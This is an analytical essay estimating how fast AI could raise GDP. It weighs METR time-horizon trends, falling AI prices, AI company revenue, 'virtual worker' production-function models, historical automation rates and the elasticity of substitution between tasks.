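Rising spending seems to account for part of the recent pace of AI progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the one before. If budgets stop growing so quickly, progress should slow.

AI's help with research could instead speed up progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October, to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Such a change has a large effect on r. If index points keep their relation to the horizon, a factor of 4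 a year becomes 4 to the power 1.9, or about 14. But the figure covers only one company, some of its gains came from catching up with rivals, and outsiders can't check the index.

### Higher reliability and real work

An employer who has to check everything and redo half of it may gain little, so the length of task AI can complete 80 percent of the time is often more relevant than the length it can complete 50 percent of the time. METR finds that the 80 percent horizon is much shorter but grows at about the same rate. One would expect this if the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape and moves towards longer tasks as models improve. METR expects the same at higher reliability but can't test this, because measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

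The tasks themselves are a bigger problem. A computer has to be able to score them, which rules out most work whose quality is a matter of opinion. They involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes along the way rarely have serious consequences. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph shows almost nothing about AI's effects on the economy, because of these limits and because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. That goes too far, since a steady trend over six years does measure something, and METR itself lists most of these limits. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Its data can't show whether Barak's messiness tax stays constant as tasks get longer.

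In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for its coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) on its researchers' actual work from January to July. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interpreted the rates as flat. If he is right, the length of real tasks that agents could complete was hardly growing, while the length of benchmark tasks they could complete doubled every few months.

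Newer figures have made that reading out of date. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with a revised method, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had more than doubled in seven months, or grown by a factor of at least 3.3 a year, which is close to METR's long-run slope.

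In his reply, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach a higher reliability, 80 percent success, only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend through the ECI would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

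Part of the gap in level exists because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The difference in growth is harder to explain, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because failure in real work depends on more than a task's length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. If some kinds of work remain difficult even when the tasks are short, success on long tasks can double while success on short ones stays below 80 percent. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

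The assumption of a fixed messiness tax holds up reasonably well at a success rate of about 50 percent, but poorly at 80 percent. Which success rate matters for GDP depends on how much it costs to find and fix the failures.

### Prices

Prices fall faster than horizons grow. Barak assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 or more each year. Epoch AI's central estimate is a factor of about 50. Epoch picked a score on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and measured how quickly the price per token fell. (Companies charge for AI by the token, which is a word or piece of a word.) Depending on the benchmark and the score, the price fell by a factor of anywhere from 9 to 900 a year.

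In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each. That explains at least some of the difference from estimates based on token prices alone, because recent models often "reason" at length before answering and so use many more tokens. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

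Both estimates follow a fixed score, and a cheap model that matches last year's best on a test may still be worse at the work. A business cares about the price of a completed task:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose the price per token falls tenfold in a year, but a newer model uses four times as many tokens and succeeds 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. An attempt that used to cost $1 now costs $0.40. Without any checking, the cost of a success falls from $2 to $0.50, a factor of 4. If a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost of a success falls from $42 to $25.50, a factor of 1.6. Even free tokens would lower it only to $25, so once AI costs much less than the person supervising it, further price cuts make little difference.

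Falling prices may not mean smaller bills either, because people move to newer models and use them more. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up from $1,500 a month earlier, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year per researcher. Few other employers would spend as freely, because OpenAI pays its own costs rather than list prices, but the most capable AI is not yet a negligible expense.

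### Sales

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, which is about 3.3 times as high. The 2026 figures are less certain. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August, and Axios reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September, from unnamed sources and without confirmation from the company. Anthropic said its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

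If the highest reports are right, the two companies' combined run rate grew from about $29 billion to $135 billion in roughly eight months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year, or about eightfold if the August figure for OpenAI is used instead of the September one.

The combined $135 billion is a little over 0.1 percent of world GDP, and it can't keep growing at this pace for long. If these sales grew tenfold each year, they would pass 1 percent of world GDP in one year, 10 percent in two, and 100 percent in three. Any estimate covering the two or three years after a 5 percent gain would therefore have to allow for much slower sales growth.

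Falling prices can widen the gap between what users pay and what AI adds to output. If the price of AI work falls tenfold and customers buy five times as much of it, sales fall by half while AI does five times the work. Sales can also overstate what AI adds. A software company might buy $60 of AI from Anthropic and sell it on inside a product for $100. Adding both companies' AI sales gives $160, but GDP counts only the final $100. Sales also include what firms spend on trials that come to nothing.

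Some of the most intensive use of AI produces no sales, such as OpenAI's use of its own agents. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing power and 40 percent of their team's staff. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build the product, but they suggest that the heaviest users get a lot of value that revenue figures don't include.

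### Which slope belongs in a growth model?

Which trend to use depends on what is being modeled. The rate at which AI prices fall suits a model of how productive machines become at tasks they already do, because a machine that costs a tenth as much does ten times the work for the same money. The rate at which AI becomes able to complete longer tasks suits a model of which new tasks machines can take over, although the modeler still has to specify how many tasks fall within each length. Sales are most useful as a check. If a model has AI adding 5 percent to GDP while AI sales stay at 0.1 percent of GDP, the modeler would need to explain why sellers capture so little of the gain.

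Multiplying the slopes together counts much of the same progress twice. When a better method lets a cheap AI model match last year's expensive one, the price of that ability falls, and the best model can usually do more for a given budget too. A growth model that multiplies a horizon factor of 4 by a price factor of 10 to get 40 therefore overstates the progress.

Even with the right slope, the link to GDP remains open. Suppose the level gain is proportional to the horizon raised to some power k. With k = 1, doubling the horizon doubles the gain. With k = 1/2, the horizon has to quadruple to double it. The rule becomes

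interval = ln(20) / (k × ln(r))

where r is now the growth factor of the horizon.

| Horizon's growth factor | k = 1 | k = 1/2 | k = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (since 2019) | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 8 (four-month doubling) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 17 (since 2024) | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

Using METR's fastest trend instead of its slowest shortens the interval by a factor of a little over two. Lowering k, which no benchmark measures, from 1 to 1/4 makes the interval four times as long.

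## AI as extra workers

No benchmark measures how strongly GDP responds to a longer time horizon, but economists have a standard formula for what extra workers add to output. Barak's second model on Windows on Theory applies this formula by treating AI as a stream of "virtual workers". Each year AI adds N of these workers, with average quality Q.

The formula is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

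Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. The exponent on L means that 1 percent more workers produce about 0.6 percent more output. Barak holds A and K fixed, so multiplying the workforce by C multiplies GDP by C^0.6. Output rises more slowly than the workforce because more workers share the same machines and buildings.

The United States has about 160 million workers. Adding 10 million virtual workers would multiply GDP by (170/160)^0.6, an increase of about 4 percent. Adding 50 million instead would raise GDP by about 18 percent, and doubling the workforce would raise it by about 50 percent. Barak warns that the calculation probably stops making sense if virtual workers outnumber people by orders of magnitude.

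Quality doesn't appear in the formula, and Barak describes it in two inconsistent ways. He first describes Q as the fraction of useful tasks that a virtual worker can do. That can't exceed 1, so an AI that does a quarter of all tasks can double its quality only twice. He then defines Q as one divided by the fraction of tasks not yet automated. This can keep doubling, but an AI that can't do anything would have a quality of 1. Holding quality fixed is simpler, with an AI that does the work of one average employee counted as one virtual worker.

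Barak suggests as a starting point that N and Q each double every year, so their product quadruples, as the time horizon does. If all progress went into raising N while Q stayed fixed, he would expect N to grow tenfold a year, because the price of a given ability falls about that fast.

### From 5 percent to a doubling

Barak doesn't use the model to work out the interval, so the figures here are this report's own arithmetic. Raising the level of GDP by a fraction G requires the workforce to grow by a factor of (1 + G)^(1/0.6). That factor is 1.085 for a 5 percent gain, which means adding 13.6 million virtual workers, and 3.17 for a doubling, which means adding 348 million.

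The second number is 25.7 times the first, so the interval is ln(25.7) / ln(r), where r is now the yearly growth factor of the number of virtual workers. The interval is 4.7 years if their number doubles each year, 2.3 years if it quadruples, and 1.4 years if it grows tenfold. Changing the exponent from 0.6 to 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, would shorten the 4.7 years only to 4.6.

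Barak's one claim about timing is that once AI provides 100,000 new workers in the United States, this sort of growth makes it the dominant source of American labour within a decade. This is barely correct if the number of new workers doubles each year. The total reaches about 205 million after ten years, having passed the human workforce of 160 million a few months earlier. If the 100,000 is instead the total number of AI workers, ten doublings give only 102 million, and AI workers outnumber human workers about eight months after the decade ends. If the number quadruples each year, AI overtakes the human workforce in about five years on either reading.

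AI would have little visible effect on GDP for most of that decade. If the number of AI workers starts at 100,000 and doubles each year, it takes about seven years to reach 13.6 million, enough to add 5 percent to GDP.

### More workers, same machines

Capital would probably not stay fixed. In this model, doubling output with the same capital cuts wages by 37 percent because so many workers share each machine. It also doubles the return on capital, which would give investors a strong reason to build more.

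If capital grows in proportion to the workforce, so does output. A 5 percent gain in output then takes 8 million virtual workers, and a doubling takes 160 million. The ratio is 20, so the ln(20) / ln(r) rule applies again.

But that would require an enormous amount of building. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at about $70 trillion in 2019, or three and a half years of output. Doubling it in 4.3 years would take nearly 60 percent of the economy's output over that time, not counting the replacement of worn-out equipment. Capital might more plausibly keep up with the first few million virtual workers and then fall behind. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, with no new capital after the 5 percent point.

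| Capital | Virtual workers at 5% | Virtual workers at doubling | Interval if their number doubles yearly | If it quadruples | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed throughout | 13.6 million | 348 million | 4.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Grows in step | 8 million | 160 million | 4.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Grows in step to 5%, then stops | 8 million | 332 million | 5.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |

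So the assumption about capital changes the interval by about a year at most. The growth rate of the virtual workforce matters far more, and it depends partly on one kind of capital, AI chips.

### What an AI worker costs to run

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap an AI worker has to be for growth to become explosive. In their model, people save a fraction s of output and invest it, partly in AI workers and partly in ordinary capital. These produce more output, and the savings from it buy more of both. Technology never improves. If one AI worker costs c, growth reaches 30 percent a year when

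c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If annual growth jumped from 2 percent to 30 percent, the economy would go from 5 percent above its old trend to double that trend in about 2.7 years.

To estimate c, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, and their best guess for the brain is 10^15 operations a second. That much computing cost $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. At that cost, the condition holds if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done. But the guess about the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save all of its output to meet the condition.

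The $15,000 figure also seems to be a mistake. It is roughly what a year of the worker's computing costs, but the formula needs the price of a worker who keeps working. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a $30,000 chip that runs for three years at 40 percent of its top speed and uses $30,000 of energy. One worker would then need about 0.6 of a chip and cost about $37,500, which raises the required saving rate to 38 percent. Wear and tear, which they leave out of the main calculation, would raise it further. But they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years. If prices have done so since 2023, a worker now costs about $16,000, and the original conclusion roughly holds for work done on a computer. Physical work would also need robots, and the industrial robots they mention cost around $100,000 each.

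Later estimates use the price of running AI models on real tasks instead of comparisons with the brain. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour, at a cost of $50 to $100. At that rate, GPT-5 could do a 2,000-hour working year of such jobs for $2,000 to $20,000. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post and a weaker source, estimates that an agent writing 100 tokens a second, 40 hours a week, on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $1,440 a month, or about $17,000 a year. That doubles once a software company adds its margin.

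None of these figures includes the cost of the people who check the work. Even so, price doesn't look like the main obstacle. At $15,000 a year each, 348 million virtual workers would cost $5.2 trillion, about a sixth of what they would add to a $30 trillion economy.

### How many workers the chips can run

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone had enough chips for about 7 million digital workers. It calculated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided that by the number of tokens in a day's work, which it estimated in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million estimate combines the two methods, with a 90 percent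 range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

Two bloggers estimated how many workers all the world's AI chips could replace, and got almost the same number as Epoch AI did for one company. Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, used METR's cost data to estimate that half an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip replaces an hour of expert work. The world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million workers. 01.me estimated 6.8 million workers for early 2026.

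Both numbers are probably too low for this purpose. They count workers who are active at the same moment, but a chip can run 168 hours a week, while an employee works about 40. If the work can be spread around the clock, 8 million active workers do as much as 34 million full-time employees. The stock of chips has also grown. *Largest AI Data Center*, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts it at 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent as the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. At Milkweed's rate of half an H100-hour per hour of work, these chips running around the clock would do the work of about 170 million full-time employees.

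Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows another check. It estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run a large open model roughly as capable as GPT-5. With requests as long as those typical of coding agents, the chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second. If a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as on METR's tasks, that is enough to do the work of 65 to 650 million full-time workers. With requests five times as long, the same chips could do the work of only 5 to 54 million.

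The American economy needs 13.6 million virtual workers to grow by 5 percent and 348 million to double. Estimates of how many the world's existing chips could run range from below the first number to above the second. All of these estimates also assume that the chips do no other work, or none beyond what they do now, and that American employers get all the virtual workers.

Estimates of growth agree more closely. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* predicted 2.25-fold growth a year. If the number of virtual workers grew only as fast as the hardware, the interval would be 4.0 years at 2.25-fold growth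 and 2.7 years at 3.4-fold.

Better software would shorten this interval. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of 3 a year. Combined with 3.4-fold hardware growth, that would give about tenfold growth a year and an interval of 1.4 years. But AI companies could instead spend those savings on making each worker more capable, which would raise Q rather than N, and 01.me expects them to do so until about 2028. Other uses also compete for the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows around tenfold a year. Hardware growth also depends on chip production. 01.me considers advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, the tightest limit on production and doesn't expect the shortage to end before 2029.

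All of this assumes that the number of virtual workers grows smoothly, but it could jump if AI becomes able to replace people when the necessary chips already exist. One commenter on the post *Counting AGIs* argues that a company with such an AI could earn more from a rented chip than any other customer, so it would outbid them all and soon be running its AI on most of the world's chips. Another replies that cloud providers have long contracts to honour, and that the company's own customers would need time to decide to buy. In that case, the interval would depend more on how quickly employers and cloud providers changed their plans than on chip factories.

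### One AI worker for one person

The Cobb-Douglas calculation adds virtual workers to human ones as if they were interchangeable, which is its least realistic assumption. If OpenAI's 7 million digital workers could have replaced any American worker, they would have raised American GDP by 2.6 percent, according to the formula. That is hard to reconcile with the faint signs of AI in the productivity figures for 2025. Some of the gap arises because people also use ChatGPT outside work, but Epoch AI itself says that its count covers only tasks that AI can already do.

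The number of workers an AI can stand in for varies a lot with the task, even for work done on a computer. 01.me gives a rough guess that an agent can produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. For ordinary desktop software, it cites the OSWorld test, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7 percent of tasks and people completed 72.4 percent. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and each step took longer as the task went on. An accounts department that works through menus and forms would get far fewer extra workers out of the same chips than a software company.

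Virtual workers may not need to do everything, though. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates the effect of AI taking over all the tasks that people can do remotely and no others. The economy doubles in the most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in the one the author thinks more likely. The economy might therefore reach Barak's end point without robots.

But the estimate assumes that AI can do all remote tasks, and it depends on how well more remote work can make up for a shortage of on-site work. If AI can do only some of the tasks a business needs, adding more copies soon stops helping. A law firm that added AI clerks, for example, would still have to wait for judges to rule on its cases.

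## From longer tasks to fewer tasks left for people

How much AI workers add to output depends on how many of an economy's tasks they can do. Barak's first model on Windows on Theory estimates this from AI's time horizon. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the human share of tasks, the fraction that people still do, is the fraction longer than the horizon.

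He also assumes that, within a job or industry, the fraction of tasks that take a person longer than time T is proportional to 1/T. If 40 percent of tasks take more than an hour, 20 percent take more than two hours and 10 percent take more than four. Each doubling of the horizon therefore halves the human share of tasks. If the horizon doubles every six months, that share falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent in two years.

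Barak describes the horizon as "proportional" to the fraction of tasks not yet automated. It should be "inversely proportional", because the fraction falls as the horizon rises. His arithmetic uses the correct relation, so the error is only in the wording.

He also explains the idea through chess ratings, an analogy he credits to Jacob Hilton. Under the Elo system, two players with the same rating have equal chances of winning. In the analogy, a task's rating is the logarithm of its length and a model's rating is the logarithm of its horizon, so a model has a 50 percent chance of "beating" a task with the same rating. The 1/T assumption means the fraction of tasks rated above E falls as exp(−E). Under METR's trend, models gain the same number of rating points every year, so they overtake the same proportion of the remaining tasks every year.

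Chess players' ratings roughly follow a bell curve, so very strong players are much rarer than exp(−E) would imply. If the difficulty of tasks followed a similar curve, AI would overtake people on a growing share of the remaining tasks each year.

### How quickly long tasks become rare

Barak calls the 1/T assumption "very rough and not really justified". A more general version has the fraction of tasks longer than T fall as T to the power −α. A small α means that long tasks are nearly as common as short ones. If the horizon grows by a factor r each year, the human share shrinks by a factor of r^α each year, and

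years for the human share to fall from h₁ to h₂ = ln(h₁/h₂) / (α × ln(r))

The table uses Barak's r of 4.

| α | Yearly factor by which the human share shrinks | Time for the human share to halve | From half of tasks automated to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1/4 | 1.4 | 2 years | 8 years |
| 0.07 | 1.1 | 7.3 years | 29 years |

The bottom row matches a milder case that Barak considers later in his post, where he calls a factor of 4 "very aggressive and arguably unrealistic" and says 1.1 may be more reasonable. With a factor of 1.1, AI would take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 75 percent.

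An α of 0.07 is hard to believe as a description of task lengths. The horizon would have to grow about 24,000-fold to halve the human share, so tasks longer than 400 hours would have to be half as common as tasks longer than a minute. A factor of 1.1 makes more sense if something other than length keeps AI from doing many tasks.

An α of 1 has the opposite problem if the power law starts with very short tasks. If it starts at one minute, only one task in 137 would take longer than GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so AI could have taken over more than 99 percent of tasks in 2025. Barak leaves the starting level open and suggests that the rapid decline might begin only when AI can do, say, eight hours of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models how AI takes over AI research, also applies the power law only to the longer tasks.

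Korinek and Suh (2024) develop the economics of this idea more fully in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs rather than how long a person takes. Walking over uneven ground, for example, is easy for people but takes a machine a lot of computation. If task complexity follows a power law (a Pareto distribution) and the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

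Korinek and Suh use this combination for their "business-as-usual" scenario, in which output grows at about the pace of the past century. The same mathematics gives Barak's faster result, two years, because of the values he chooses for α and r.

In their faster scenarios, complexity has an upper limit, so machines can eventually do every task. They set full automation at five years away in one scenario and twenty in another, to match a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. These dates are assumptions, so they aren't evidence of which distribution is right.

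### Seventy years of automation

We can check the speed against history. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate the share of tasks in American private business that machines have taken over since 1950. They define the automation rate, x, as the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The last column of the table gives the average rate that their estimated shares imply.

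| Year | Automated share | Human share | Automation rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 1.6% a year |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 1.9% a year |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 1.7% a year |

At the average rate of about 1.7 percent a year, the human share of tasks halves every 40 years, and automation takes 160 years to go from half of all tasks to 97 percent. Measured the same way, the rate in Barak's milder case is 9.5 percent a year, more than five times as fast. That is also more than twice the rate in computer manufacturing, which had the highest average of the industries Jones and Tonetti studied, at 4.2 percent. Software publishing averaged 3.2 percent and retail 1.6 percent.

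The human share of tasks has been declining exponentially, though very slowly. The proportion of remaining tasks automated each year has stayed nearly constant, while the number of percentage points added each year has fallen by more than half. If the automated share had kept rising in a straight line at its 1950–1975 pace, it would have reached 97 percent by 2023 instead of 81. Barak, who had seen charts from an earlier version of this work, describes past automation as "linear" and says an exponential decline in the human share would break with it. The later figures don't support this, since a much faster decline would change the rate of the trend but not its shape.

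Jones and Tonetti got these figures from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an AI system. They had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry instead. They first asked the tool to list about 150 essential tasks in each industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. In car making, examples include assembling engines and fitting windscreens. They then asked the tool to estimate how far the industry had automated each task at dates roughly ten years apart, and averaged the estimates, weighting every task equally.

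Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". In slides from January 2026, they list Google's Gemini as a second source to check the results, and in a draft from the same month, they call the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their findings. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The prompts could also use editing, since the one printed for motor vehicles asks the model to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

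They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate. In Barak's main case, the tasks left for people shrink by a factor of 4 a year, which is about 80 times the historical rate. Even a large error in the estimates would leave most of that gap.

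Requiring that every task already existed in 1950 leaves out work that people have taken up since, so the human share of everything done today could be higher than 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti treat most seemingly new tasks as new ways of doing old ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Korinek and Suh reach a similar view by dividing work much more finely. To them, writing prompts for AI is a new job made up of old steps, such as deciding what you want and judging what you get.

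### Does a task's length determine whether AI can do it?

Barak's model assumes that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason to expect this. If a task has n steps, an AI model makes an error at each step with probability ε, and one error ruins the whole task, then the chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. With a 1 percent error rate, the AI model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with half that error rate, 138. The horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves, so a large rise in the horizon can come from a much smaller fall in errors.

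If ordinary work behaved like this, a model that succeeded on 60 percent of tasks of one length would succeed on fewer than 1 percent of tasks ten times as long.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a far smaller drop, from 60 to about 53 percent. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work, and kept to those with a substantial text component. They gave examples of these tasks to 41 language models and asked people experienced in the work whether a manager would accept the results without edits. In about half of the job families, longer tasks were not detectably harder for the models.

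The speed of progress in this study depends on the measure used. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates. Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success greatly increases that length. The failure rate, by contrast, halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 percent to just over 70 percent.

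If the human share of these tasks is the share on which AI fails, AI would take 9 to 11 years, instead of two, to go from doing half of them to doing 97 percent. Matching that decline in the human share to the 2.7-month doubling gives an α of only 0.08 to 0.10, close to Barak's milder case. Here α is low because task length predicts failure only weakly, and this doesn't require 400-hour tasks to be common.

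This is the most direct evidence available on Barak's premise, and it counts heavily against an α of 1. The results may understate what AI can do, because the newest models in the study date from 2025 and the evaluators judged written answers. Agents that can run programs and correct their own mistakes might do better. The results may also overstate AI's abilities, because the tasks exclude purely physical work and the 60 and 70 percent figures include answers that were only just good enough. If the trend continued, success on most of these tasks would reach between 88 and 97 percent by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as a fast scenario.

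In the same survey, task lengths don't seem to follow the 1/T pattern either. Most tasks took people between one and ten hours, with fewer at either extreme, more like the bell curve of chess ratings. If two thirds of tasks fell in that range and length alone decided what AI could do, AI would go from doing half of all tasks to doing 97 percent in about a year and a half, slightly faster than in Barak's model. The shape of the distribution therefore matters less here than whether length is really what limits AI.

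Very short tasks can also be difficult to hand over. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) uses AI models to rate 18,796 O*NET tasks and finds that an agent is most likely to be able to take over a task completely when the task takes a person about 12 minutes. Shorter tasks are often moments within physical or personal work, such as a step in caring for a patient. Longer tasks combine several steps, and one step that needs a person, such as a signature, prevents full automation. AI models supplied both the ratings and the task lengths, so 12 minutes is a rough figure. But the explanation fits the weak effect of task length in the survey by Mertens and colleagues.

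The share of tasks left for people depends heavily on what counts as one task. If AI can do nine of a task's ten steps, that share is 100 percent when you count whole tasks and 10 percent when you count steps.

### Tasks, hours and wages

Barak counts every task equally, so a five-minute email counts as much as a month-long audit. Counting hours of work instead changes his result, even if the 1/T pattern holds exactly. Tasks twice as long are half as common, so each doubling of task length covers the same total hours of work.

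Suppose tasks range from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, a span of about 17 doublings. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over another 6 percent of working time. Going from half of all hours to 97 percent takes about eight doublings, or four years, twice as long as when we count tasks. The human share of hours also falls by the same amount with each doubling, instead of halving. The transition takes longer because AI must also take over the rare, very long projects that hardly affect a count of tasks.

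Most of an economy's tasks can be automated without most of its income going to capital. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. People therefore earned 58 percent of all income in 2023 for the fifth of tasks they still did.

If reliable performance improves more slowly than performance at a 50 percent success rate, as Naam's estimates for real work suggest, the share of tasks left for people also falls more slowly. And if nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail, people still have to check them all, so the task isn't fully automated at the start or the end of Barak's two years.

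### Physical work and tasks that stay human

Barak may be right about desk work, but most industries also involve physical tasks. If half of an industry's tasks are physical and people still do all of those, while AI already does half of the desk tasks, people do 75 percent of all tasks. Suppose that over the next two years AI reaches 97 percent of the desk tasks, as in Barak's model, while machines take over physical tasks at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year. The human share then falls to about 50 percent and barely changes after that, unless capable, affordable robots become available.

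Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Automating some of these depends on robotics, while automating others depends at least partly on whether people would accept a machine. Korinek and Suh cite priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work a society might reserve for people even if machines could do it.

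Such tasks set a floor for the human share. If 5 percent of tasks always stay with people and the rest follow Barak's model, the human share falls from 50 percent to 16 percent after one year and 8 percent after two, compared with 12.5 and 3 percent without the floor. By the fourth year it is just over 5 percent and has almost stopped falling, however fast the horizon grows. Early data would not clearly show whether such a floor exists, because the two paths start so close together.

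## How the remaining human tasks limit output

The remaining human tasks limit GDP less when people are more willing to replace what stays scarce with what AI makes cheap. If a clinic's AI reads scans and writes notes almost instantly, the clinic can still see only as many patients as its doctors have time for, unless some patients accept an automated consultation.

### The elasticity of substitution

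Economists measure that willingness with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the quantity rises by less than the price falls, so the cheaper task takes a smaller share of spending. Every task is then essential, and the scarce ones are the weak links that limit output. According to Conversable Economist, this idea owes much to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the rubber O-ring seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

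The calculation with virtual workers excluded this problem by assumption. It treated AI and human workers as interchangeable, which means an infinite elasticity of substitution between them, and its Cobb-Douglas formula sets the elasticity between labour and capital at 1.

Take an economy with two tasks, A and B, each with half of all spending and an output of 1. Total output is

Y = (½ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

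With σ = 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (½/A + ½/B), the harmonic mean of A and B. The table shows total output as machines produce more of A while B stays at 1.

| σ | Twice as much A | Ten times as much A | Unlimited A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | unlimited |

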